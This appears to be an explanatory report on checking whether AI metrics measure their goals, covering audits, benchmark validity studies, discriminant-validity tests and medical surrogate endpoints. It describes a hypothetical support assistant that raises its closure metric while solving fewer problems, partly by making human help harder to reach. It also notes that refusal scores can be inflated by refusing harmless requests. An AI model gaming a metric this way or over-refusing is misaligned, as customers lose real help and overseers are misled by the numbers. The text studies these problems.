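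Gliddon (2026), in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*, reports that the state replaced its AI Ethics Policy with a new policy in August 2026. Agencies must now register every AI use case, assess it if the registration process requires them to, and refer high-risk and critical-risk cases to an AI Review Committee. The policy is not mandatory for local government, universities or outside suppliers.

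The assessment starts with 16 questions on topics such as the system's autonomy and the data it uses. According to Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*, an agency can answer them in about 15 minutes while a project is still an idea. The previous version could take more than 40 hours and let agencies rate their own risk, whereas the new one calculates the rating from their answers.

If a government agency ran the support assistant, it would probably get a high rating. NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for services. The chatbot would need privacy, cyber security and legal reviews, and would go to the committee. But the committee's advice isn't binding, and the agency keeps "full decision-making authority", according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* page.

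An assistant with a bad metric could pass all of these checks. CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI* lists the ten dimensions of risk behind the new assessment, including irreversible harm, sensitive data and human override. None covers whether the system's target measures its goal. The assessment's rating is also a proxy metric. Its developers tested it on more than 2,400 use cases, but only 20 were reference cases for checking whether it gave the right level of risk.

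The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme also reviewed proposals before funding them, and applicants didn't make the final decision about which problems needed attention. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains that applicants filled in an ethics checklist, and that outside experts then screened proposals and looked more closely at serious or complex issues.

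### A prototype for outside auditors

Kim and colleagues designed a more general procedure for outsiders to assess an AI system, from the first idea to monitoring after launch. The assessors interview everyone from senior managers to the people the system affects, collect documents and data, and grade the project against a table of good practice.

The early questions are close to a metric audit. Assessors ask managers whether they formally assessed the system's value, what alternatives without AI they considered, and how they will measure its impact. They ask designers how they translated the real problem into an AI problem. A team gets the lowest mark for this translation if it never deliberately considered different ways to do it. The support company would have got this mark, because it took a field from its log. The highest mark requires a team to have explored several options in depth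 and done preliminary work on their implications before choosing.

The researchers tried the procedure on two systems, interviewing four people about the document-tagging tool and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They learned that the firm had started the tagging project largely because its leaders wanted "to show that they're doing something in the AI domain", with little evidence that it was feasible. A staff member who used the housing tool wanted to know what effect it had on people but had no way to find out.

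These findings are useful, but they come from looking back at existing projects. The firm had already abandoned the tagging tool, and the housing tool was in testing. The researchers also didn't collect the systems' data or performance results, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the grading of outcomes. The grading table needs some work too. Read literally, it gives a project the top grade for the outcome of stakeholder engagement if the project has incorporated none of the stakeholders' input, which is presumably a wording error.

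Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also gave their views. Most thought the procedure was comprehensive and usable, though one repeatedly called it too high-level. Another could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment. Kim and colleagues agree that companies currently have little incentive to. They suggest that when resources are short, an assessment might be most valuable at the start, when problems are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there. Kim and colleagues' funders included a university centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services.

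### Delay, paperwork and missing evidence

An audit can delay a good project. If waiting for the phone survey costs the support company £30,000 in lost savings, the cost of the study rises to £50,000, and the study pays for itself only if $q$ is above 12.5%. If the survey also misses three in ten bad metrics, $q$ has to be above about 18%. For a small, easily reversed project, it may be better to build first and test later. A funder can also screen proposals quickly and save full audits for the expensive or doubtful ones. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a first screening by staff could halve the number of proposals their faculty panel has to read.

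Reviews can also turn into paperwork. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. One Stanford researcher said the last round of questions felt like "busy work" because the answers weren't going to change the research. Dawson and colleagues propose reviewing research afterwards as well as beforehand. Reviewing afterwards should be easier for metrics than for ethics, because later tests can show whether a metric the auditor approved was any good. It would also create consequences for an auditor who approved a bad one. Another Stanford researcher doubted that the panel should have much power over funding when it faced no consequences for approving a harmful project.

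Applicants may learn to write what reviewers want to read. In early statements at Stanford, researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began asking for specific measures to reduce each risk. Applicants can learn to supply those too. But writing the statement did make some people think. One engineer described a team spending two hours imagining bad uses of its technology because it didn't want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. A metric auditor is better protected against polished answers because they can draw their own sample from the records, and a team would find it much harder to influence 600 phone calls that somebody else makes.

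The most serious objection is that none of these studies compared audited projects with similar unaudited ones. At Stanford, some researchers applied partly because of the ethics review, and the surveys came only after it, so the survey answers can't show how much the review changed. The trials by Kim and colleagues also had no comparison group.

A large funder could test whether audits reduce bad metrics by choosing at random which proposals to audit, then checking every project's metric by hand a year later. If audits cut the share of bad metrics from 40% to 20%, the funder would need about 160 projects to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At Stanford's first-year rate, that would take about four years. A single company can't run such an experiment, but it can record each audit's verdict alongside later test results and stop paying for audits if they rarely catch problems.

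## Checking the metric against other measures

Once a project is funded, its team can collect data that the auditor did not have. An early use of that data is to compare the metric with other measures. A good metric agrees with other measures of the same goal (convergent validity) and differs from measures of other things (discriminant validity). Agreement alone can mislead, since two survey questions will agree if customers in a good mood give high marks to everything.

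### Two concepts, two methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske published the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, a way to check both kinds of validity at once. You measure at least two concepts, each in at least two ways, and put all the correlations in one table.

Suppose the support company wants to know whether a customer who stays away for seven days has had the problem solved. It collects four numbers for each of 1,000 conversations. The log shows whether the customer stayed away and how few messages the conversation took. A survey asks whether the problem was solved and whether the conversation felt quick. These are invented results:

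| | Solved (log) | Quick (log) | Solved (survey) | Quick (survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved (log): customer stayed away | (1.00) | | | |
| Quick (log): few messages | 0.55 | (1.00) | | |
| Solved (survey) | 0.35 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Quick (survey) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | (0.75) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. The log scores 1.00 because the same query always returns the same answer, and the survey figures come from asking some customers twice. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomic assessments, lists Campbell and Fiske's main rules for reading such a table. Applied to this one, they give:

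- The reliabilities should be the highest numbers in the table, and they are.
- Two measures of the same concept should correlate well even though the methods differ. The figure is 0.60 for "quick" but only 0.35 for "solved".
- Those two figures should be higher than the correlations where both the concept and the method differ, which are 0.15 and 0.20. They are.
- They should also be higher than the correlations between different concepts measured by the same method, which are 0.55 for the log and 0.40 for the survey. The figure for "quick" passes, but the one for "solved" fails.

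Not coming back therefore correlates more strongly with short conversations than with customers' reports that their problem was solved. One explanation is that customers who give up stop writing early and don't come back, which would push both log measures in the same direction. The company should phone some customers who had short conversations before it trains anything on this metric.

Noise in the survey can't explain the low figure. Random error pulls a correlation towards zero, and a standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without it:

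$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{r_{XX}\, r_{YY}}} = \frac{0.35}{\sqrt{1.00 \times 0.80}} \approx 0.39$$

Here $r_{XY}$ is the observed correlation and the other two terms are the reliabilities. Even a perfectly consistent survey would correlate only slightly more strongly with the log.

### What benchmark developers report

Few AI benchmarks come with a comparison of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks, selected from 46,114 papers at leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Of the 445 papers, 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

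Even the 53.4% is generous, since it includes developers who only said their design captured what users want. The percentages are also approximate. Two people reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

The review's worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems whose developers describe it as a probe of informal reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model can fail for reasons other than poor reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression that the scoring software evaluates, so that arithmetic slips don't lower the score. They also suggest rating how much each problem depends on reading and how much on logic. Models do markedly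 worse on new questions of the same type, probably because the originals have leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they ask for more clarity from anyone who wants to use the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks with one another, a step most developers skip. The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for aspects of safety such as bias. The traditional method compares a new measure with an already validated one, but hardly any validated benchmarks exist. The team therefore grouped the benchmarks by what their developers say they measure, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly.

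Before comparing anything, they removed eight benchmarks with untrustworthy rankings. Four no longer separated the best models from the middling ones. On the other four, the rankings depended on whether a model followed the answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, call for a single-word reply, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 sampled questions is a route with two steps. A model that follows the instructions gets those questions wrong, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all of them.

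Scores on capability benchmarks in the same group mostly correlated with one another, but scores on safety benchmarks often did not. Within the groups for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. A good score on one bias benchmark is therefore little reason to expect a good score on another.

The capability benchmarks, by contrast, agreed even when they were supposed to measure different things. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark ranked models about as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. A test on individual questions gave the same result. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the models' answers and predicted them both with a single ability score per model and with a separate score for each benchmark. If the two benchmarks measure different things, separate scores should predict much better.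 The table shows the gain in AUC from using separate scores. AUC measures ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate scores |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and reasoning | 0.016 |
| Knowledge and knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Refusal and refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal and over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

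Separating reasoning from knowledge helped less than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. Separating refusal (turning down harmful requests) from over-refusal (turning down harmless ones) helped far more, and Desai and colleagues treat these as concepts that the benchmarks distinguish.

That reading is open to doubt. Models that do well on refusal tend to do badly on over-refusal, and a single ability score cannot represent two benchmarks whose scores move in opposite directions. The researchers reversed the scores for two other groups of safety benchmarks to avoid this problem, but do not report doing so here. The large gain may therefore come from one trait, strictness, which refusal benchmarks reward and over-refusal benchmarks penalize. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 134 models, supports this interpretation. It places two refusal benchmarks at one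 end of a single factor and an over-refusal benchmark at the other, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Either way, a refusal score is hard to interpret alone, because a developer can raise it by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

Some safety benchmarks, including those for ethics, privacy and bias, also correlated more closely with capability than with one another. A better score on one of these may just mean that the model is more capable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tried to remove that influence from benchmarks for AI agents by adjusting for the models' scores on knowledge tests. After the adjustment, the safety score on the AgentHarm benchmark had a correlation of 0.13 with one measure of safe behaviour and 0.72 with another. These figures are rough because each comparison used only about 20 models, but they suggest that a team should check a safety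 score against the particular behaviour it cares about.

### When format matters more than concept

Two benchmarks can correlate because they collect and score answers in similar ways. Some use multiple choice, some look for an exact match with a stored answer, and some ask another language model to judge free text. Desai and colleagues estimated how well a shared concept and a shared format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks, using the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they grouped the formats into only two categories, "judged by a language model" and "everything else", the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept disappeared.

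This is good evidence that format matters, but the exact comparison is shaky. Campbell and Fiske's design measures every concept by every method, and benchmark developers have never coordinated to produce such a set. In this sample, a language model judges all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension ones, so format and concept overlap heavily and a regression cannot easily separate their effects. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, is still informative because it ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like other refusal benchmarks.

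The bias benchmarks provide a cleaner comparison because several of them test for both race and gender bias. If these benchmarks measured those two concepts, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree better than gender and race scores from the same benchmark, but the researchers found the reverse.

They also tested whether particular benchmarks belonged in a different group. For each one, they took its average correlation with the benchmarks in the other group and subtracted its average correlation with those in its own group, ignoring the sign of each correlation. BBQ, a bias benchmark, produces both an accuracy score and a bias score. The accuracy score's average correlation was 0.15 higher with the reasoning benchmarks than with the bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

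This may be because a model can get the questions wrong through bad reasoning as well as bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. This matters because companies often report the accuracy score as their only bias result when they release a model, and an improvement in it could come entirely from better reasoning.

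A developer of a new benchmark can run this test without repeating the whole study, which took about 1,050 hours on high-end processors. The researchers released their data, so the developer only needs to score some of the same models on the new benchmark.

### Two ways to misread a correlation

A low correlation does not always mean a measure is bad. Doctors assess newborn babies with the APGAR score, which adds up five signs such as heart rate and muscle tone. The signs need not correlate, because the score summarizes separate things that matter. Desai and colleagues give this example as a caveat to their results. "Safety" may also cover several separate properties, in which case weak agreement among safety benchmarks reflects the differences between those properties rather than poor measurement.

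The team should use its definition of the goal to decide which case applies before it sees the correlations. If the support company defines good service as solving problems, being quick and being polite, the three need not correlate, and it should report each separately. But if two measures are both meant to count solved problems, a low correlation means that at least one of them is wrong.

High correlations can mislead too. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks and pointed out that two explanations fit equally well. The benchmarks might measure one underlying capability, or they might measure several that improve together as developers release better models. A partial correlation, which estimates the relationship between two benchmarks $A$ and $B$ among models of the same age, helps to tell these apart:

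$$r_{AB \cdot T} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AT}\,r_{BT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AT}^2)(1-r_{BT}^2)}}$$

where $T$ is the release date. If both benchmarks had a correlation of 0.85 with release date (an invented figure), their correlation of 0.79 would fall to 0.24.

Model size causes a similar problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) shows that when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract "capabilities" from benchmark scores, the main capability they find tends to be a stand-in for model size. In Kearns's alternative, size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, with measurement error added. On a large set of public results, this approach predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws did.

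Adjusting for size or date can also remove too much. If larger models reason better, the adjustment removes some of the real differences in reasoning ability, so it is safest to report the correlation before and after adjusting. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability, which could account for some of the overlap they found between reasoning and knowledge.

### A test for the wrong prediction

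A matrix requires several measures of each concept, but a team with a predictive model often has only one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test for that situation. The test checks whether a model predicts its intended target better than it predicts something that should not be its target, such as race. A benefits office could use it to check whether a fraud score predicts proven fraud better than it predicts nationality.

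The test has five steps:

1. Choose one or more *permissible* outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the goal, and an *impermissible* one. Each must be a yes-or-no outcome.
2. Using a set of held-out cases, convert the model's score into a probability for each outcome separately. The method, called Platt scaling, fits the curve $p = 1/(1+e^{As+B})$, where $s$ is the score and $A$ and $B$ are constants chosen for that outcome.
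3. On a fresh set of cases, work out how wrong each probability was for each person. A common measure is the log loss, which is $-\ln p$ if the outcome happened and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it did not.
4. Test whether the losses tend to be higher for the impermissible outcome. With several permissible outcomes, rank all the losses for each person and check whether the impermissible one tends to rank worst.
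5. Correct for the number of tests, since a team that runs enough of them will eventually pass one by luck.

The last step uses Holm's correction. With four tests and an overall error rate of 5%, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0125, the next below 0.0167, the third below 0.025 and the largest below 0.05. Testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

The test starts by assuming that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as a permissible one, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. A pass is evidence against that assumption. Any other result is inconclusive, because the model may have a real fault or the sample may be too small. A correlation between the score and race is not enough to fail a model, since race may be related to the true goal through past inequality.

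Coston also advises teams to list every model they might test, including any fallback versions, before they start. If the model still doesn't pass with a large sample, the team should reconsider the choice of target instead of adjusting the model until it passes.

### Law school and COMPAS

The main example is an invented admissions model trained on real data about US law students. It uses entrance test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible outcomes are first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam.

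The model passed for gender. Of the four outcomes, gender was the worst predicted for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for 2.4%. The model failed for race, coded as white or non-white, which was the best predicted outcome for 91% of students. Coston also tried a version trained to hide information about race, and it failed too.

The other example is COMPAS, the risk score for US defendants. The permissible outcome was a new arrest within two years, and the impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. The p-value was close to 1 for age and 0.0255 for race, just above the corrected threshold of 0.025 for two tests, so both results are inconclusive. A single test for race at the usual 5% level would have passed, and an appendix that reports the tests without the correction lists it as a pass.

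### A low loss without any signal

The law-school result for race has a weakness. The calculation that follows is not Coston's. Imagine replacing the model's score with random numbers. Platt scaling would then give everybody roughly the same probability, equal to the share $\pi$ of people with the outcome, and the average log loss would be

$$H(\pi) = -\pi \ln \pi - (1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)$$

This is highest when an outcome is evenly split and low when it is lopsided. In the law-school data, 93% of the students are white. An appendix to the paper also tests high family income, which about 8% of students have.

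| Outcome | Share in the larger group | Loss of a constant prediction | AUC of the real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades above the median | 50% | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| White or non-white | 93% | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| High family income or not | 92% | 0.28 | 0.54 |

Random numbers would thus "predict" race with a much lower loss than they would grades. Ranking the losses makes this worse, because it counts people and largely ignores the size of the few bad errors. Every white student would have a loss of 0.07 for race and 0.69 for first-year grades. If slightly fewer than 93% of students passed the bar, as the paper's other figures suggest, race would be the best predicted outcome for about 93% of students. Coston's figure for the real model was 91%, so it is not evidence that the score contains information about race.

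The paper says that calibrating the score to each outcome removes the effects of different base rates, but it removes only one of them. The raw score predicts grades, so its values centre on 50%. Comparing them directly with race, where 93% of people share the same outcome, makes the score look worse at predicting race than it is. Calibration corrects this by moving the predictions towards 93%, but this also gives race a low loss simply because most people share the same outcome.

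The appendices don't resolve the objection, and one illustrates it. The score barely predicts high family income, with an AUC of 0.54, but the model also failed the test for income. The p-value was about 1, and the loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases. A constant prediction would do the same. Another appendix checks the method by treating overall grades as impermissible, and the test correctly did not pass the model. That check can't expose the problem because both outcomes it compares are measures of grades. A better check would use an irrelevant outcome that 7% of people share, such as having a birthday in the last 26 days of the year. No admissions score could predict that, but by this calculation the model would still fail.

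The conclusion about race is nevertheless right, for a different reason. AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is, and the score's AUC was 0.89 for race, compared with 0.76 for passing the bar and 0.63 for first-year grades. The losses contain some of the same signal. The average loss for race was 0.50 lower than for first-year grades, while constant predictions would give a gap of only 0.44. The remaining 0.06 is how much more the score reduced the loss for race. (It would be about 0.03 if 94% of the students are white, the figure in one appendix.)

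The test can miss how well the score predicts race. In the version trained to hide race, the score's AUC for race fell from 0.89 to 0.64, a large improvement, but the p-value was close to 1 both times. The score still predicts race about as well as it predicts passing the bar (AUC 0.65).

The COMPAS result for age changes more. About 21% of the defendants were under 25, judging by the paper's figures, and about 45% of all defendants were re-arrested. Constant predictions would therefore have a loss 0.17 lower for age than for re-arrest. The actual gap was 0.14, so the score reduced the loss for re-arrest slightly more than the loss for age. The AUCs were also close, at 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for age. This test gives no reason to think that COMPAS does little more than pick out young defendants, though it may. The result for race is more reliable, because the share of defendants who were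 Black was similar to the share who were re-arrested.

The same flaw can let a bad model through. If the permissible outcome is lopsided and the impermissible one is evenly split, random numbers will pass. One remedy is to compare how much of the constant prediction's loss the score removes for each outcome:

$$G = 1 - \frac{\text{loss of the calibrated score}}{H(\pi)}$$

Random numbers have a $G$ of about zero for every outcome, however common it is. A team could compare $G$ for the permissible and impermissible outcomes, resample the data to see how uncertain the difference is, and report the AUCs as well. The rest of Coston's procedure would still apply, including choosing the outcomes in advance and correcting for multiple tests.

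No version of the test can show that the permissible outcome is a good proxy. A model of arrests could easily pass the test for both age and race and still provide little information about crime.

### When there is no trusted measure

Often a team has nothing reliable to compare its metric with. It can still check a sample of cases by hand and use that sample to correct the metric. The support company could take 300 customers who stayed away and 300 who returned, and find out by phone what happened. If it found the shares assumed earlier, 90% solved among the 5,000 who stayed away and 30% among the 1,000 who returned, the estimate would be

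$$5{,}000 \times 0.90 + 1{,}000 \times 0.30 = 4{,}800$$

solved problems, give or take about 180. The company has to repeat the check when the assistant changes, but it never needs to phone all 6,000.

The people doing the checking may disagree, so at least two of them should judge the same cases independently. Simple agreement makes them look better than they are. If each of two reviewers calls 90% of problems solved, they will agree on 82% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

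$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement, here 88%, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. An apparently good result becomes a poor one. Kappa is strict when nearly all the cases fall into one category, so it helps to include plenty of doubtful cases in the sample.

*Measurement Without Validity* recommends Cohen's kappa when the same two reviewers sort every case into categories, and a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, when some ratings are missing or the number of reviewers varies. It proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether to deploy a system. These thresholds are a matter of judgment, but they are more useful than none. The paper also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported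 no measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

Good agreement between reviewers is not enough to show that they are right, because two reviewers who read the same misleading transcript will make the same mistake. Giving one of them the customer's account history, or letting one phone the customer, is a better check than adding a third reviewer of the same transcript.

Experts are most useful for judging whether a metric leaves out part of the goal and whether individual cases make sense, but they are less good at predicting how a test will work in practice. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined MMLU-Pro, a benchmark whose questions experts had reviewed, and found some questions on which models that were stronger overall did no better than weaker ones. Such questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Experts should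 therefore review the results as well as the questions.

The same paper shows what a team can learn from a metric's own data when it has no second measure. One set of bAbI questions is meant to test basic deduction by asking which animal somebody is afraid of. The researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The scores therefore depended partly on which animals a model tended to name. The support company could similarly check whether its metric varies more with product type or day of the week than with anything related to solving problems.

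A team can also combine several imperfect measures, on the theory that their errors will cancel out. Kearns makes this argument for benchmarks. It works only if the errors are different. If $k$ measures have errors of the same size $\sigma$, and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the error in their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging four measures with unrelated errors cuts the variance by 75%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four measures cuts it by 37.5%, and no number of measures can cut it by more than half. The company would therefore gain more from one phone survey than from three extra fields in the log. Before averaging its measures, it should also look at the cases where they disagree, because it needs to hear from customers who stay away but report an unsolved problem.

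If none of these checks produces convincing evidence, the team can still use the metric to support a smaller claim. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, point out that a high score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. The support company would label the number on its dashboard "no follow-up within seven days" instead of "resolved", and would not use it to decide how many support staff to cut.

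## Testing whether improving the metric improves the goal

Before the support company releases a new version of its assistant, it needs to know whether a change that raises the metric will also advance the goal. Comparing the metric with other measures doesn't establish this, even if they correlate well, because the comparison covers only past cases.

Suppose the company sorts a week's conversations by the difficulty of the problem. These invented figures add up to the earlier totals:

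| Problem | Conversations | Closed by assistant | Solved by anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5,000 | 4,500 (90%) | 4,525 (91%) |
| Complicated | 5,000 | 1,500 (30%) | 3,875 (78%) |

Conversations about simpler problems are more likely to be both closed by the assistant and solved, so the correlation between closing and solving doesn't show that closing more conversations gets more problems solved. A new version can't make the problems simpler, so it can close more conversations only by keeping some that used to go to staff. That could leave fewer problems solved, because on complicated problems the assistant solves 50% of the conversations it closes, while staff solve 89% of theirs.

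Suppose the company builds another new version. Like the earlier one, it closes 7,000 conversations a week, but it solves only 68% of them. Staff still solve 90% of the other 3,000.

| Version | Share closed | Solved by assistant | Solved by staff | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60% | 4,800 | 3,600 | 8,400 |
| New | 70% | 4,760 | 2,700 | 7,460 |

The metric rises by ten points, and 940 more customers a week go without a solution. Moving 1,000 complicated conversations from staff to the assistant would account for about 390 of these, and the rest must come from worse answers.

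The direct way to find this out is a randomised experiment, which technology companies call an A/B test. The company randomly assigns each customer to one version, so that difficult problems are about equally common in both groups, and then compares the results. Checking about 290 conversations per version by hand would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as this one, and is little enough work to do before every release.

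Testing whether a change improves the goal is harder when the effect takes months or years to show, or is too small to detect by hand. People then use a proxy metric, called a *surrogate*, to decide whether a change or treatment improved the goal. Much of the theory of surrogates comes from medicine, where mistakes with them have killed patients.

### Drugs that improved the surrogate

After a heart attack, frequent premature heartbeats are a sign that a patient is at risk of sudden death. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, but according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, they had no verified evidence that the drugs prevented sudden deaths.

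The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the practice. Its patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour. The investigators gave 755 of them one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and gave 743 a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because the drugs were doing harm. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that patients on the drugs had 3.6 times the placebo group's risk of death from an irregular heartbeat and 2.5 times its risk of death from any cause (95% confidence interval for the latter 1.6 to 4.5).

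A change can improve a metric and still harm the goal, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with better outcomes, but the treatment's overall effect on the outcome is harmful.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the year of CAST's first results, the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for trusting a surrogate. Let $W$ be the treatment (1 for patients who get it and 0 for the rest), $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the outcome that matters. The conditions are usually written as four criteria:

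1. The treatment affects the surrogate: $P(S \mid W) \neq P(S)$.
2. The treatment affects the outcome: $P(Y \mid W) \neq P(Y)$.
3. The surrogate is associated with the outcome: $P(Y \mid S) \neq P(Y)$.
4. For people with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome: $P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S)$.

A trial of the new assistant would satisfy the first three criteria. The share of conversations closed rises from 60% to 70%, the share of all conversations solved falls from 84% to 74.6%, and closed conversations are solved at a different rate from the others. The fourth criterion fails because the current version solves 80% of the conversations it closes and the new one solves only 68%, so a closed conversation is weaker evidence of a solved problem under the new version.

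The fourth criterion is the most important, and it is hard to meet because the surrogate must capture every route by which the treatment affects the outcome. Even meeting it doesn't prove cause and effect. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the criteria don't account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome.

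### How a better surrogate can go with a worse outcome

A treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. In the simplest case,

$$\text{effect on the outcome} = ab + d$$

where $a$ is the effect on the surrogate, $b$ is how much the outcome improves for each unit of the surrogate, and $d$ is the effect by other routes. If $d$ is negative and larger than $ab$, the treatment does harm. The usual explanation of CAST is of this type, since drugs that suppress harmless extra beats can also trigger fatal rhythms.

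*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which concerns survival in medical trials, distinguishes two cases. If a drug's toxicity is unrelated to its effect on the surrogate, a larger improvement in the surrogate can still predict longer survival. But toxicity may grow in proportion to the improvement. Suppose improving the surrogate by $a$ changes survival by $ba$, while toxicity changes it by $d = -ka$. The total effect is then $(b-k)a$, which is zero when $k = b$, however much the surrogate improves.

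A hidden common cause can also make the surrogate look more useful than it is. For example, people with a lot of free time use a video service more this week and are more likely to be using it next year. A company that estimates $b$ from its records will attribute some of the effect of free time to this week's viewing. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such estimates exaggerate long-term benefits, and that a change could raise engagement now while reducing the number of people who stay.

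The paradox can occur without either problem if the surrogate improves for some people but worsens for those to whom it matters most. Suppose an assistant answers 80 simple questions ten minutes sooner and 20 urgent ones ten minutes later. Replies arrive six minutes sooner on average, and any user would benefit from a faster reply. But if each minute matters five times as much for an urgent question, the slower replies lose 1,000 units of benefit while the faster ones gain only 800.

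### Comparing effects across past experiments

A company that has run many randomised tests can use them to check a proxy. For each test that measured both the proxy and the long-term outcome, it estimates the effect on both, then looks at whether tests that improved the proxy more also improved the outcome more. Each test counts as one data point, however many customers took part.

Suppose the support company finds four old tests:

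| Change tested | Share closed (points) | Share solved (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer help pages | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Better search of product manuals | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| Fewer questions before the first answer | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Button for reaching a person made harder to find | +4.0 | −2.5 |

In the first three tests, each extra point of closures came with about 0.7 points of solved problems. At that rate, the new version should raise the share of problems solved by seven points, but it lowers it by 9.4. The fourth test gives reason to doubt that prediction, because it raised closures by keeping customers away from staff. It resembles the new version more than the other three do, though a statistician might treat it as an outlier.

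Real tests add a technical problem. The same customers supply both numbers, so their errors are related. If the group that gets the new version happens to contain more loyal customers, both its early and its later results will look good. Let $s_j$ and $y_j$ be the true effects of test $j$ on the proxy and the outcome, and let $e_j$ and $u_j$ be the sampling errors in the two estimates. With many tests, an ordinary regression of one set of estimates on the other gives a slope of

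$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, y) + \operatorname{Cov}(e, u)}{\operatorname{Var}(s) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

If the proxy is useless, $\operatorname{Cov}(s,y) = 0$. But if both variances are 1 and $\operatorname{Cov}(e,u)$ is 0.5, the slope is still 0.25, entirely because of noise. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to see this in real data by shuffling the records of who got which version. No test then has any true effect, but a strong relationship between the two metrics can still appear.

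One correction is to split each test's customers at random into halves A and B. The halves share the same true effects but have independent errors, so the corrected slope is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{s}_A, \hat{y}_B)}{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{s}_A, \hat{s}_B)} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, y)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}$$

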